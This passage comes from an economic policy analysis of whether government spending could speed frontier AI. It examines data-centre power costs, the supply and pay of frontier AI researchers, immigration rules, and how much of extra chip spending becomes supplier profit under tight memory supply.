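Another option is to use the grid except when it is short of power. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional explains. They estimated that the average cut would last 1.7 hours, which a battery could cover. A two-hour battery for a 1 GW site would hold 2 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $200 million at $100 per kilowatt-hour,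 before installation.

The 76 GW estimate covers only generation, so the new sites would still need lines, substations and transformers. A utility also has to agree to connect a customer on these terms and trust the customer to cut demand when asked. The battery might run out during a long heatwave, and the developer would then have to slow its chips or start a generator.

### One gigawatt, powered or idle

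At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, a 1 GW site would cost at least $33 billion. If three-quarters of that goes on short-lived equipment, as in Microsoft's recent spending, the chips and other hardware cost about $25 billion. Over a useful life of five years, they lose about $5 billion in value a year, whether or not anyone uses them.

Now suppose the owner builds an expensive gas plant to run the site. It buys 1.5 GW of machines to allow for breakdowns, pays $3,000 per kilowatt and writes off the whole plant in five years. The site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year at full power, and gas and upkeep cost an assumed $50 for each one:

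machines: 1.5 million kW × $3,000 ÷ 5 years = $0.90 billion a year

gas and upkeep: 8.76 million MWh × $50 = $0.44 billion a year

total: about $1.34 billion a year, or $153 per MWh

| Choice for one year | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buy grid power at an assumed $60 per MWh, if available | $0.5 billion |
| Run the expensive gas plant | $1.3 billion |
| Leave the equipment idle | $5.0 billion |

The owner would be better off leaving the chips idle only if power cost more than about $570 per MWh, over nine times the assumed grid price. If the machines cost twice as much, the total would still be only $2.2 billion. The result also holds if the hardware costs $20 billion and lasts six years, since idling would then cost $3.3 billion a year. These figures exclude interest, which would raise the cost of both the idle chips and the gas plant.

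The example assumes that the owner already has the chips and nowhere else to run them. A company with many sites can send the chips to another building, and one that hasn't ordered yet can wait to order until the power is ready. In those cases the loss from a delay is the profit or research the company misses, which is harder to measure.

The calculation also applies to only one buyer. If every developer orders small turbines at once, waiting times and prices for those turbines will rise too, and the last buyers will gain much less than the first.

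### Delays that money shortens

Money helps most where a developer can buy a substitute for whatever is causing the delay. Smaller generators can replace a large turbine, and a battery can supply some of the power the site would otherwise draw from the grid at peak hours. An on-site plant may also remove the need for some of the largest transformers, although the site still needs its own electrical equipment.

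Money helps much less when a buyer needs the large turbine itself. SoftBank has paid more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for a site in Ohio, but Strazik doesn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029. GE Vernova plans to raise output to 30 GW a year by 2030 and doesn't think it needs more capital to meet current demand. A public grant to the company would therefore probably add little output, and a public order would join the queue behind SoftBank's.

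Developers also need permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, argues that the United States can build enough gas supply and power plants for AI, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Long waits for turbines make this too optimistic about equipment, but it fits Texas after August 2026. Connection studies, air permits, zoning decisions and moratoriums all depend on officials or voters. Developers can hire better engineers and lawyers, offer to pay for grid upgrades or move to another state, but they can't buy approval.

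Paying for electricity is therefore mostly a poor way for a government to get more computing soon, because developers with chips already have good reason to pay several times the usual price. Hiring more staff for connection studies and permit reviews would cost far less and might save more time. Federal land, permit waivers and emergency orders to power plants could also reduce some delays, though many others depend on state and local governments.

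## Whether funding can increase the number of frontier AI researchers

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). A developer with money can clearly hire, but it is less clear how many of those people do frontier research and how many of the researchers came from a rival. Studies of American science in the 1980s and 1990s found that bigger budgets raised scientists' pay quickly but increased their number slowly. The supply of frontier AI researchers probably responds more to funding, because people can move in from neighbouring fields, but a public project would still have to hire many of its senior staff from existing developers.

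### How many there are

A frontier-capable researcher here means someone who could join a team building a frontier model and within weeks make useful decisions about its data, its training methods or the software that runs it across thousands of chips. Nobody publishes a count of these people. At best, developers disclose their total staff numbers, often late. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI, it had to assume that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

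Staff totals are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database counts only the main AI division at a company like Google, which leaves out some support staff, whereas OpenAI's total includes them. A growing share of new jobs also have little to do with research. Over about a year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI. Their shares of existing staff may be lower.

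If 20–40% of Anthropic's staff meet the definition, the company has about 1,100–2,100 frontier-capable researchers. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each have about as many, the five together have roughly 5,000–11,000. Both assumptions are guesses, and the total excludes Chinese developers.

| Group | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic staff, September 2026 | 5,300 | Includes sales, legal and other support staff |
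| Frontier-capable researchers at Anthropic | 1,100–2,100 | The 20–40% share is a guess |
| The same at five developers | 5,000–11,000 | Assumes that the other four match Anthropic |
| "Foundation model" practitioners in North America, mid-2026 | Over 8,000 | A software vendor's guess, with a looser definition |

The last row comes from a blog post by MoClaw, which also guesses that there were fewer than 500 such people before 2023 and about 5,000 at the end of 2024. These counts deserve little weight, but the number has surely grown. MoClaw thinks quality varies much more now than it did when almost everybody in the field was exceptional. If only people who have led a major part of a frontier training run are counted, there might be a few hundred.

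### When research money turns into pay

The economist Paul Romer set out the basic problem with a simple identity. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, treats scientists and engineers as the only input to research, so that:

research spending = number of researchers × average pay

If the number of researchers is fixed, a 10% increase in spending raises their pay by 10% and produces no additional research. A single company with a grant can still hire more researchers and will think the grant worked, but those researchers will have left other employers. Romer separates this problem from the question of whether a subsidy replaces private money. Even if every public dollar adds a full dollar to research spending, all of it can go into wages.

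In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee compared federal spending on research and development (R&D) with the pay that scientific staff reported in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Pay rose significantly when federal spending rose, particularly in occupations close to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal R&D spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

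Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay increase, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about Goolsbee's findings. That makes federal spending a more likely cause than a general rise in engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, when the usual method finds 130 to 150 units of extra research, the true figure is about 100. This is a good reason to discount the expected effect of a research budget by a quarter to a third. Most of the extra research remains, so the result doesn't support the claim, which people sometimes cite it for, that the money only raises salaries.

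Romer considers the objection that research money also buys equipment, which may be easier to get than people. He answers that equipment made up only 5–7% of university research spending, so a government that wants more equipment should subsidise it directly. The proportions are very different in frontier AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, or about $1.9 million per employee in three months. Some of that computing served customers, but a general subsidy to an AI developer would probably still go mostly towards chips, where it would run into shortages of memory and packaging before it raised salaries much.

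A second reply is that a government might move scarce researchers to better projects, but Romer thinks that even strong supporters of research subsidies hesitate to claim that officials choose projects better than companies do. The third reply, and the most important for AI, is that higher pay eventually brings more people into research.

### How quickly newcomers arrive

Romer doubted that American universities would respond much. Among white students, 21% of those entering university planned to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13% of those graduating had done so, and the drop was worse for minority students. He partly blamed the universities, because one that wants to keep its departments at their existing sizes can discourage students from science by grading it harder. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level maths courses got an A or a B,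 compared with 85% in English.

Foreign students responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, the annual number of American science and engineering doctorates earned by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

Romer's pessimism about American students looks somewhat dated. He noted that the number of computer science degrees had shown no strong trend during the personal computer and internet booms, but it more than doubled in the 2010s. Students seem to choose fields with good jobs, though the response took most of a decade.

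People who already have technical training can become frontier researchers much sooner. In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described hiring theoretical physicists "who learn fast" and senior people from leading companies, according to Contrary Research. Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, then deliberately slowed hiring to protect quality. It then added more than 4,000 people in under two years. Many of them work in sales or support, but growth on that scale would have been difficult if the need to protect quality had strictly limited hiring.

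Staff numbers at some frontier companies were at least doubling every year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Doctoral programmes cannot expand nearly that fast, so most of the new researchers must have come from other fields or other employers. Only those from other fields add to the total, and public data do not separate the two groups.

Newcomers also need time to become useful. A physicist can learn the mathematics of AI models from papers, but handling failures across tens of thousands of chips takes practice, and only a few companies have that many chips. Experienced staff have to spend time teaching them. A new public laboratory with a large budget but few experienced people might therefore take a year or two to become productive, even if it recruits well.

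The results of a public programme would depend heavily on the supply elasticity of researchers. Suppose that 5,000 researchers earn an average of $2 million a year, $10 billion in all, and the government adds $1 billion to that total.

| Assumed supply elasticity | Extra researchers | Public cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No gain at any cost |
| 0.2 | About 80 | $12 million a year |
| 1 | About 240 | $4 million a year |
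| 3 | About 370 | $2.7 million a year |

If the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay is 0.2, most of the billion goes on raises for people already in the field. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for frontier AI. The elasticity is probably low over a few months, but developers have grown so quickly that it is probably well above 0.2 over several years.

### Whom the bidding of 2025 moved

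In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering members of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta disputed his description of the offers, but it hired a wave of OpenAI researchers that summer. A year later most moves were to Anthropic or back to OpenAI, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026). It lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab from January 2025 to late August 2026.

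None of these moves changed the total number of researchers at the five companies. This is only weak evidence that funding cannot increase the total, because Keenable lists only moves between the five and would miss a physicist who joined from a university. Very large offers may also have persuaded people outside the field to retrain, which would take years to show. The list is better evidence that a company may have little time to benefit from expensive recruits before researchers start moving to its rivals.

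Companies also pay heavily to keep their staff. Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. About $48 billion of that was in options that holders could not yet exercise. Employees usually lose such options if they leave, so another employer has to make up for the loss. Divided evenly among the staff of 5,300, these options would be worth about $9 million per person, although the real distribution is surely very uneven.

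Anthropic's stock-market listing may loosen this hold. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Some newly rich researchers might then care less about salary and be easier for a public project to recruit. Others may retire or start companies.

Founding new companies spreads the same people more thinly. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes several start-ups led by former OpenAI staff, including Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science, and Worktrace AI, which automates office work. Investors gave these companies plenty of money, but at least at first this probably left fewer experienced people building frontier models.

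### Government salaries

The General Schedule, the standard pay scale for US federal office staff, has a maximum salary of just under $200,000 a year. A $100 million signing bonus equals about 500 years of that salary. Ordinary offers to researchers are far lower, but a government laboratory using this pay scale would still be outbid in most cases.

It could get around the scale by using contractors, as the Energy Department does at most of its national laboratories. Some researchers might also accept less money. Romer cites work by Scott Stern, who found that people with doctorates would take substantially lower pay to keep doing science.

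Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds and freedom to choose their technical approach. A national project with a very large computing cluster could offer the computing power and perhaps the influence, but government oversight and secrecy rules might limit researchers' technical freedom. Most of the people such a project would want already work on frontier models, so recruiting them would shrink the AI companies' own teams.

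### Doctorates and academic computing

Romer recommended paying for training directly. He proposed about $1 billion a year in grants to universities that produced more science and engineering graduates, aiming for 100,000 extra degrees a year at about $10,000 each. He also proposed fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study. The government would promise these fellowships to talented students before they started university, so that they could choose the right courses.

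This would be cheap by AI standards, since four technology companies spend $1 billion on capital projects in about half a day, but it would be slow. A school-leaver who received Romer's fellowship offer in 2027 would finish the funded study in about 2034. Even someone who already has a first degree needs four to eight years for a doctorate, so a programme that began in 2027 would produce its first extra doctorates between 2031 and 2035. The spending makes sense for a government that expects AGI in the late 2030s or later, but if AGI comes around 2030, the students will still be studying.

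Funding academic computing could help people already at university become AI researchers. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot called the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time they could not otherwise afford. Students can learn a good deal from training small models, and a few hundred chips may be enough to turn a capable mathematician into someone a frontier developer would hire. No plausible grant would let universities train frontier models. Anthropic's computing bill is about $110 million a day, so a $100 million grant would cover less than one day. For a government that wants more researchers within two or three years, funding academic computing is probably a better use of money than outbidding Meta.

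### Immigration

Immigration is the quickest way for one country to get more trained people, and the United States already depends on it. According to Romer, 39% of computer science doctorate holders in the country in 1993 were foreign-born. The gain for AGI is smaller than for the country. A researcher who moves from Google DeepMind in London to its California office adds nothing to frontier AI as a whole, but a mathematician whose home country has no frontier developer may add a lot.

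Many skilled foreigners work in the US on H-1B visas, which an employer must request. In September 2025 President Trump set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers, mainly for people coming from abroad. The fee did not apply in the same way to foreign graduates of American universities who switched from student visas, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026). Existing holders and renewals were exempt, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*.

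In October 2026, the government was not collecting the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June, a federal judge in Boston had ruled for 20 states that challenged the fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Trump extended the fee in September, to last until September 2027, but on 30 September a judge in California also blocked the agencies from enforcing it. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) says the government intends to collect the money if higher courts lift the orders. The administration appealed the California ruling on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026), and two other appeals courts were considering similar cases.

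In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate rule that could replace it. The rule would charge $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the annual limit on new H-1B visas. The department had not finalized it by early October.

Frontier developers could afford either fee. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the twelve months before its October filing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and $100,000 is about 1.5% of that. Universities and small companies would find the fees much harder to afford, so the 2025 fee could reduce the number of future researchers more than it reduces hiring by frontier developers. The proposed fee would mostly spare universities, because Congress exempted them from the annual limit.

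The annual cap on H-1B visas may matter more to developers than the fees do. Companies together can get 85,000 new visas a year, and the government runs a lottery when they ask for more, so a company can't secure a visa for a particular researcher by paying extra. The Labor Department also recently suspended eight companies, including Microsoft, from a step that most employers must complete before a foreign worker gets a green card, Financial Express reports. The government could reverse such restrictions at almost no cost, and in the short run that might bring in more capable people than a large salary budget would.

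### AI systems that do research work

If AI can do part of a researcher's job, the number of people may matter less. According to Mint, Anthropic told investors that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a post that September, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

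OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It believes it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

Both companies measured themselves, and both want investors to believe that their research is speeding up. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. The coding figures are probably accurate as counts, since the company gave them in a legal filing, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research. When code takes almost no effort to write, engineers will produce many more experiments and tools, and the extra ones may be less useful.

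Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently doubled about every month. This doesn't show how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The result fits the companies' own descriptions, in which AI does more and more of the execution while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

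Developers' hiring suggests that their models can't yet replace researchers. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold over roughly the period in which each engineer's code output rose 45-fold, and developers were still hiring researchers from one another in the summer of 2026. But developers may expect their models to be able to replace these people soon. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which the company tells investors it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. Some researchers expect this too and worry that their skills will command high pay for only a short time, according to Axios.

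Automated researchers would also need chips. A company that uses a thousand copies of a model in place of an engineer it can't hire has to run them on computing power it could otherwise use for training or for customers. If AI does ease the shortage of researchers, it will worsen the shortage of computing power.

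## Who captures extra spending when chip supply is fixed

In the third quarter of 2026, the combined revenue of SK hynix, Samsung's chip division and Micron was nearly $190 billion higher than a year earlier. By the companies' own figures, about 90% of the increase became operating profit. Much of that profit was probably economic rent (payment above what a supplier needs to provide the input), because memory shipments had grown far less than revenue. A government that spends billions more in such a market should expect most of the money to become profit for suppliers, at least for the first year or two.

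### What 10% more spending buys

The effect of extra spending follows from the supply elasticity. Set today's price P and quantity Q both at 1, and suppose that supply responds to price with a constant elasticity e:

Q = P^e

total spending S = P × Q = P^(1+e)

so Q = S^(e/(1+e))

For small changes, a 1% rise in total spending therefore raises the quantity by e/(1+e)%. The table shows the effect of a 10% rise in total spending.

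| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in quantity | Rent in each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | None | 100 cents |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 83 cents |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 50 cents |
| 3 | 2.4% | 7.4% | 25 cents |

The last column accounts for the cost of making the extra chips. Every chip sells at the same price, although suppliers would have made most of them for less. The difference between that price and the lowest price suppliers would have accepted, added up over all chips, is S/(1+e), so 1/(1+e) of each extra dollar is rent.

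The elasticity of 0.2 is a rough figure for DRAM supply over a few months in 2026. Nobody has a good figure for finished AI chips, but their supply probably can't respond much more than DRAM supply can while memory is the binding constraint.

The formula also assumes that the price rises until demand matches supply. That isn't quite true of TSMC, which rations its wafers. Under rationing, extra money buys few additional wafers and doesn't raise their price much. Much of the rent goes to customers such as Nvidia that get an allocation and can sell the finished chips for whatever the market will pay.

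### Where a government's chips come from

Suppose a government buys chips equal to a share g of the existing market, whatever they cost. Private buyers cut their purchases by n% for every 1% rise in price, so n is the elasticity of private demand. If the price rises by p%, suppliers make e × p% more and private buyers give up n × p%. These two amounts together have to cover the government's purchase:

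e × p + n × p = g, so p = g/(e + n)

rise in total supply = g × e/(e + n)

loss to private buyers = g × n/(e + n)

With g = 10%, e = 0.2 and n = 1, the price rises by about 8.3%, total supply rises by 1.7% and private purchases fall by 8.3%. Five of every six chips the government buys would otherwise have gone to somebody else. It therefore has to buy six chips to add one to the world's supply, and because the price has risen, each added chip costs it more than six times the original price.

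An n of 1 means that private buyers keep their budgets the same in dollars and accept fewer chips. The true value is uncertain, and it changes the result quite a lot:

| Supply elasticity e | Private demand elasticity n | Rise in price | Rise in total supply | Loss to private buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8.3% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
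| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

These formulas are accurate only for small changes. For a 10% purchase with e = 0.2 and n = 1, solving the equations exactly gives a price rise of 9.0% instead of 8.3%, but nearly the same quantities. For a purchase equal to half the market, the formulas give 8.3% more supply, while the exact answer is 10.5%. A larger problem is that a purchase of that size would push prices well outside the range from which anyone has estimated an elasticity.

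The largest AI companies probably had an n below 1 in 2026, since they responded to higher component prices by raising their budgets. The first row of the table shows a market made up of such buyers. They give up fewer chips to the government, but the price has to rise much further to bring about the extra supply.

Makers of phones and PCs have been more sensitive to price. In April Microsoft forecast a fall in its revenue from PC makers that buy Windows, and attributed about six percentage points of the fall to a weaker PC market as memory costs raised prices. Samsung's own phone and appliance division is one of the displaced buyers. It lost 800 billion won (about $600 million) in the third quarter, and Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026) links the loss to the cost of memory.

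Who loses supply depends on what the government buys. A large order for ordinary server memory would take some of it from phones and laptops, with little effect on AI developers. An order for HBM would take nearly all of it from other AI chips, because AI companies already buy almost the whole supply.

### What the suppliers earned

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, and TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan.

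Memory makers' profits have grown much faster than either company's. SK hynix's operating profit was 11.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix unveils shareholder return plan worth S$96 billion* (2026). Over the following year, it rose by 72 trillion won, while revenue rose by about 80 trillion. Samsung's chip division made 7 trillion won on sales of 33.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics sets new sales record in Q3 on chip boom*. A year later, it made 106.5 trillion on sales of 147.1 trillion, according to The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026). Micron's revenue was $42.9 billion higher in its latest quarter than a year before, and its operating profit was $40.1 billion higher, according to accounts from Micron (2026).

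SK hynix thus turned 90% of its additional revenue into operating profit, Samsung's chip division 87% and Micron 93%, while Nvidia turned 71%. ASML, which makes lithography machines, is a step further up the supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) and Hargreaves Lansdown's *ASML (Q3 Results)* (2026) cover its results.

| Company | Operating margin, latest quarter | Profit compared with a year earlier | Source |
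|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 67% | 2.2 times | Nvidia |
| TSMC | 58.7% | 1.7 times (net, per share) | Focus Taiwan |
| SK hynix | 80% | 7.3 times | SK hynix |
| Samsung, chip division | 72% | 15 times | The Tribune; The Korea Herald |
| Micron | 81% | 12 times | Micron |
| ASML | 44% | More than twice | Tom's Hardware; Hargreaves Lansdown |

A high margin isn't necessarily scarcity rent. Nvidia's gross margin was already 73.4% a year earlier, so it probably owes more to good designs and weak competition than to the shortages of 2026. Some of any chipmaker's profit also pays for earlier factories and research, and a supplier that didn't expect to recover that money would stop investing.

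The rise in the memory makers' margins is better evidence of rent. SK hynix's operating margin rose from 47% to 80% in a year, according to Infobae's *SK Hynix logra ventas récord y triplica el beneficio* (2026). That is too fast for new plants or cheaper production to explain much of it. Selling more valuable products also raised margins, and Samsung's revenue from HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, more than tripled in one quarter. But most of the increase came from higher prices. Micron's average DRAM price had risen by more than 60% in one quarter earlier in the year, according to Ansari and Garg's *Micron postQ* (2026).

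### One dollar spent on Nvidia chips

Memory also makes up a growing share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13–14%.

If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges around the two memory figures are 48–56% and 60–67%, so the rise looks real. The ranges overlap if every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction at once. Even if the rise is real, it is weak evidence of rent, because newer chips carry far more memory, which would cost more even if memory prices stayed constant. The estimates also stop before the large DRAM price rises of 2026.

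These shares allow a rough calculation of where a dollar spent on Nvidia's chips ends up. Nvidia keeps 67 cents as operating profit, spends 8 cents on research and other running costs, and pays 25 cents to make the goods. Suppose all 25 cents went on components in Epoch AI's proportions, and that the suppliers earned their usual margins on them:

| Who receives it | Cents received | Operating profit, in cents |
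|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, after paying suppliers | 75 | 67 |
| Memory makers, at an 80% margin | 16 | 13 |
| TSMC, for logic and packaging, at 58.7% | 7 | 4 |
| Makers of other components | 2 | Not counted |
| Total | 100 | About 84 |

The total is probably somewhat too high, because Nvidia also pays for networking equipment and assembly, where margins are likely lower, and its HBM contracts may give the memory makers less than they earn on other products. Still, the calculation suggests that the physical work of making an AI chip accounts for only a small part of its price. A government with enough bargaining power could in principle get chips much more cheaply, but offering more money is unlikely to help it negotiate a lower price.

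Nvidia's gross margin fell by only 0.2 percentage points from the previous quarter, although memory had become much more expensive. Nvidia either passed the increase on to its customers or had fixed its memory prices in advance. If it can pass costs on, a government that bids up the price of memory will also raise the price of Nvidia chips for every buyer, including itself.

### How much of the capex growth was inflation

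In April, Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. Without those price rises the same plan would have cost about $165 billion, so they added about 15%. About two-thirds of Microsoft's spending was then going on processors and other short-lived equipment. If the price rises were all in that equipment, it had become roughly a quarter more expensive.

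Price rises mattered even more to the change from one quarter to the next. Microsoft's capital spending rose from $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $41 billion in the second, and the company had expected component prices to account for about $5 billion of that increase. Counting the full $9 billion as new computing capacity would overstate the real increase by a factor of two or more, since leases also affected the total.

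Microsoft's forecast has since fallen to $170 billion because of an accounting change and a delay, not cheaper components. In July Microsoft cut the figure to about $175 billion after it began assuming that its data centres will last 25 years instead of 15. More of its leases now count as operating leases, which are not part of capex. Its investment plans did not change. In October it cut another $5 billion because rented computing capacity was late. Microsoft was still paying more for memory and storage in that quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call.

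Meta gave a vaguer account. In April it raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $10 billion, to $125–145 billion, according to Newsmax's *Meta Lifts Capex Forecast, Doubles Down on AI* (2026). Thubron's *Meta's AI bill keeps growing as spending forecast jumps to $145 billion* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attributed most of the increase to higher component costs and extra data-centre spending for future years. He did not say how much each contributed, so higher prices could account for most of the $10 billion or much less.

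If component inflation took the same 13–15% of all four large technology companies' budgets, it would account for around $100 billion of the roughly $730 billion they planned to spend in 2026. That is nearly as much as a new Manhattan Project would spend at its peak. The real figure could be much lower, because Amazon and Google design many of their own AI chips and may have bought memory on different terms.

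### Whether high profits bring more supply

One reply is that this rent can still increase supply later, because it goes to the few companies that know how to build more memory and logic plants and gives them both the cash and a reason to build. A memory maker with an 80% margin earns back the cost of a new plant quickly if prices hold, and can build it without borrowing. On this view, supply elasticity is low in 2026 but rises later, partly because buyers overpaid that year. If it eventually reaches 3, a 10% rise in spending buys 7.4% more chips.

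Suppliers' investment plans partly support the argument. Samsung raised its chip investment by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion), and is preparing another increase for 2027. Micron spent $27.4 billion on capital projects in its 2026 financial year. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). In June, Samsung and SK hynix announced a joint plan to invest 800 trillion won ($599 billion) in a new chip-making hub in south-western Korea, according to Business Standard's *Samsung keeps shattering profit records as AI boom lifts chip demand* (2026).

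ASML's order book is perhaps the most convincing evidence, because memory makers can't expand far without its machines. ASML expects sales of memory-related equipment to rise by about 75% in 2026 and EUV revenue by more than 45%. It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a pace of 68 a year, compared with at most about 55 a year in 2021–2024.

Yet investment has risen much less than profit. Samsung's chip profit grew 15-fold in a year (Mint, *AI chip shortage could worsen in 2027*, 2026), while its chip investment grew by 62%. Profit started from a low level and nobody could order 15 times as many machines, so comparing the growth rates is a little unfair. But Samsung's chip division made more profit in one quarter than it will invest in the whole year.

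Much of the money is going to shareholders instead. Samsung plans to return 90–110 trillion won for 2026, more than it is investing in chips. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won, nearly seven times the previous year's amount, with more than 30 trillion in dividends and more than 60 trillion in share buybacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The company has promised shareholders at least half of its free cash flow, according to Segye Ilbo's *SK하이닉스 분기 매출 100조 돌파… 대규모 주주환원으로 주가 부양 나서* (2026). Part of the payout comes from selling shares in the Japanese chipmaker Kioxia, not from SK hynix's own memory sales.

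Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter, 43% of its net profit, and its board had just approved another $150 billion of buybacks. ASML spent about €4.1 billion on its own shares in a quarter when its free cash flow was €11.4 billion. Micron returns much less, with a dividend of 15 cents a share that costs it less than $200 million a quarter. That leaves nearly all of its cash available for new plants, but its capital spending was only 31% of its operating cash flow in the 2026 financial year, and it ended the year with $73.5 billion of cash and investments.

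Samsung's chip investment in the third quarter was about 26% of its chip division's operating profit, so the two companies put a quarter to a third of their earnings into new capacity. With an elasticity of 0.2, $100 of extra public spending would give suppliers about $83 of rent. If they reinvested the same share of it, about $20–25 would go into plant and machines. This estimate may be too high, because the shares are averages over all their profit, and companies that already have more cash than they can use will probably invest a smaller share of any additional profit.

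Reinvested money also takes years to increase output. Most of Micron's planned spending increase will go to building clean rooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later. Some of the money may only raise the price of ASML's machines, because ASML expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. Its gross margin has already risen from 51.6% to a record 57.5% in a year, although strong sales of upgrades explain part of that.

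High profits lead to more factories, but the suppliers don't need still higher profits to build them. Their payouts are strong evidence that a lack of money isn't holding them back. They have to wait for machines and buildings, and they are probably also cautious about the next downturn. SK hynix says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment to demand and profitability. A long-term purchase contract would do more to reduce that caution than paying a high price for one year.

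### Profits outside the United States

Most of the rent on memory goes to South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix earned about $142 billion, or 76%, of the three memory makers' roughly $186 billion in operating profit in their latest quarters. TSMC's profits go to Taiwan and ASML's to the Netherlands. The US government would recover some of the money it spent on a programme through tax on Nvidia and Micron, but little of what it paid to foreign suppliers.

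By the earlier calculation, most of the profit from spending on Nvidia chips goes to an American company, while most of the profit from spending directly on memory goes to companies outside the US. Company nationality is only a rough guide to who gains, because these companies all have shareholders around the world.

The reinvested part also goes mainly to Asia. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter and South Korea for 31%, compared with 13% for the United States. Where the factories are built makes little difference to when AGI arrives, as long as chips can still cross borders. It matters more to a Congress that wants its money to build American industry, because buying more chips at high prices would mostly pay for factories elsewhere.

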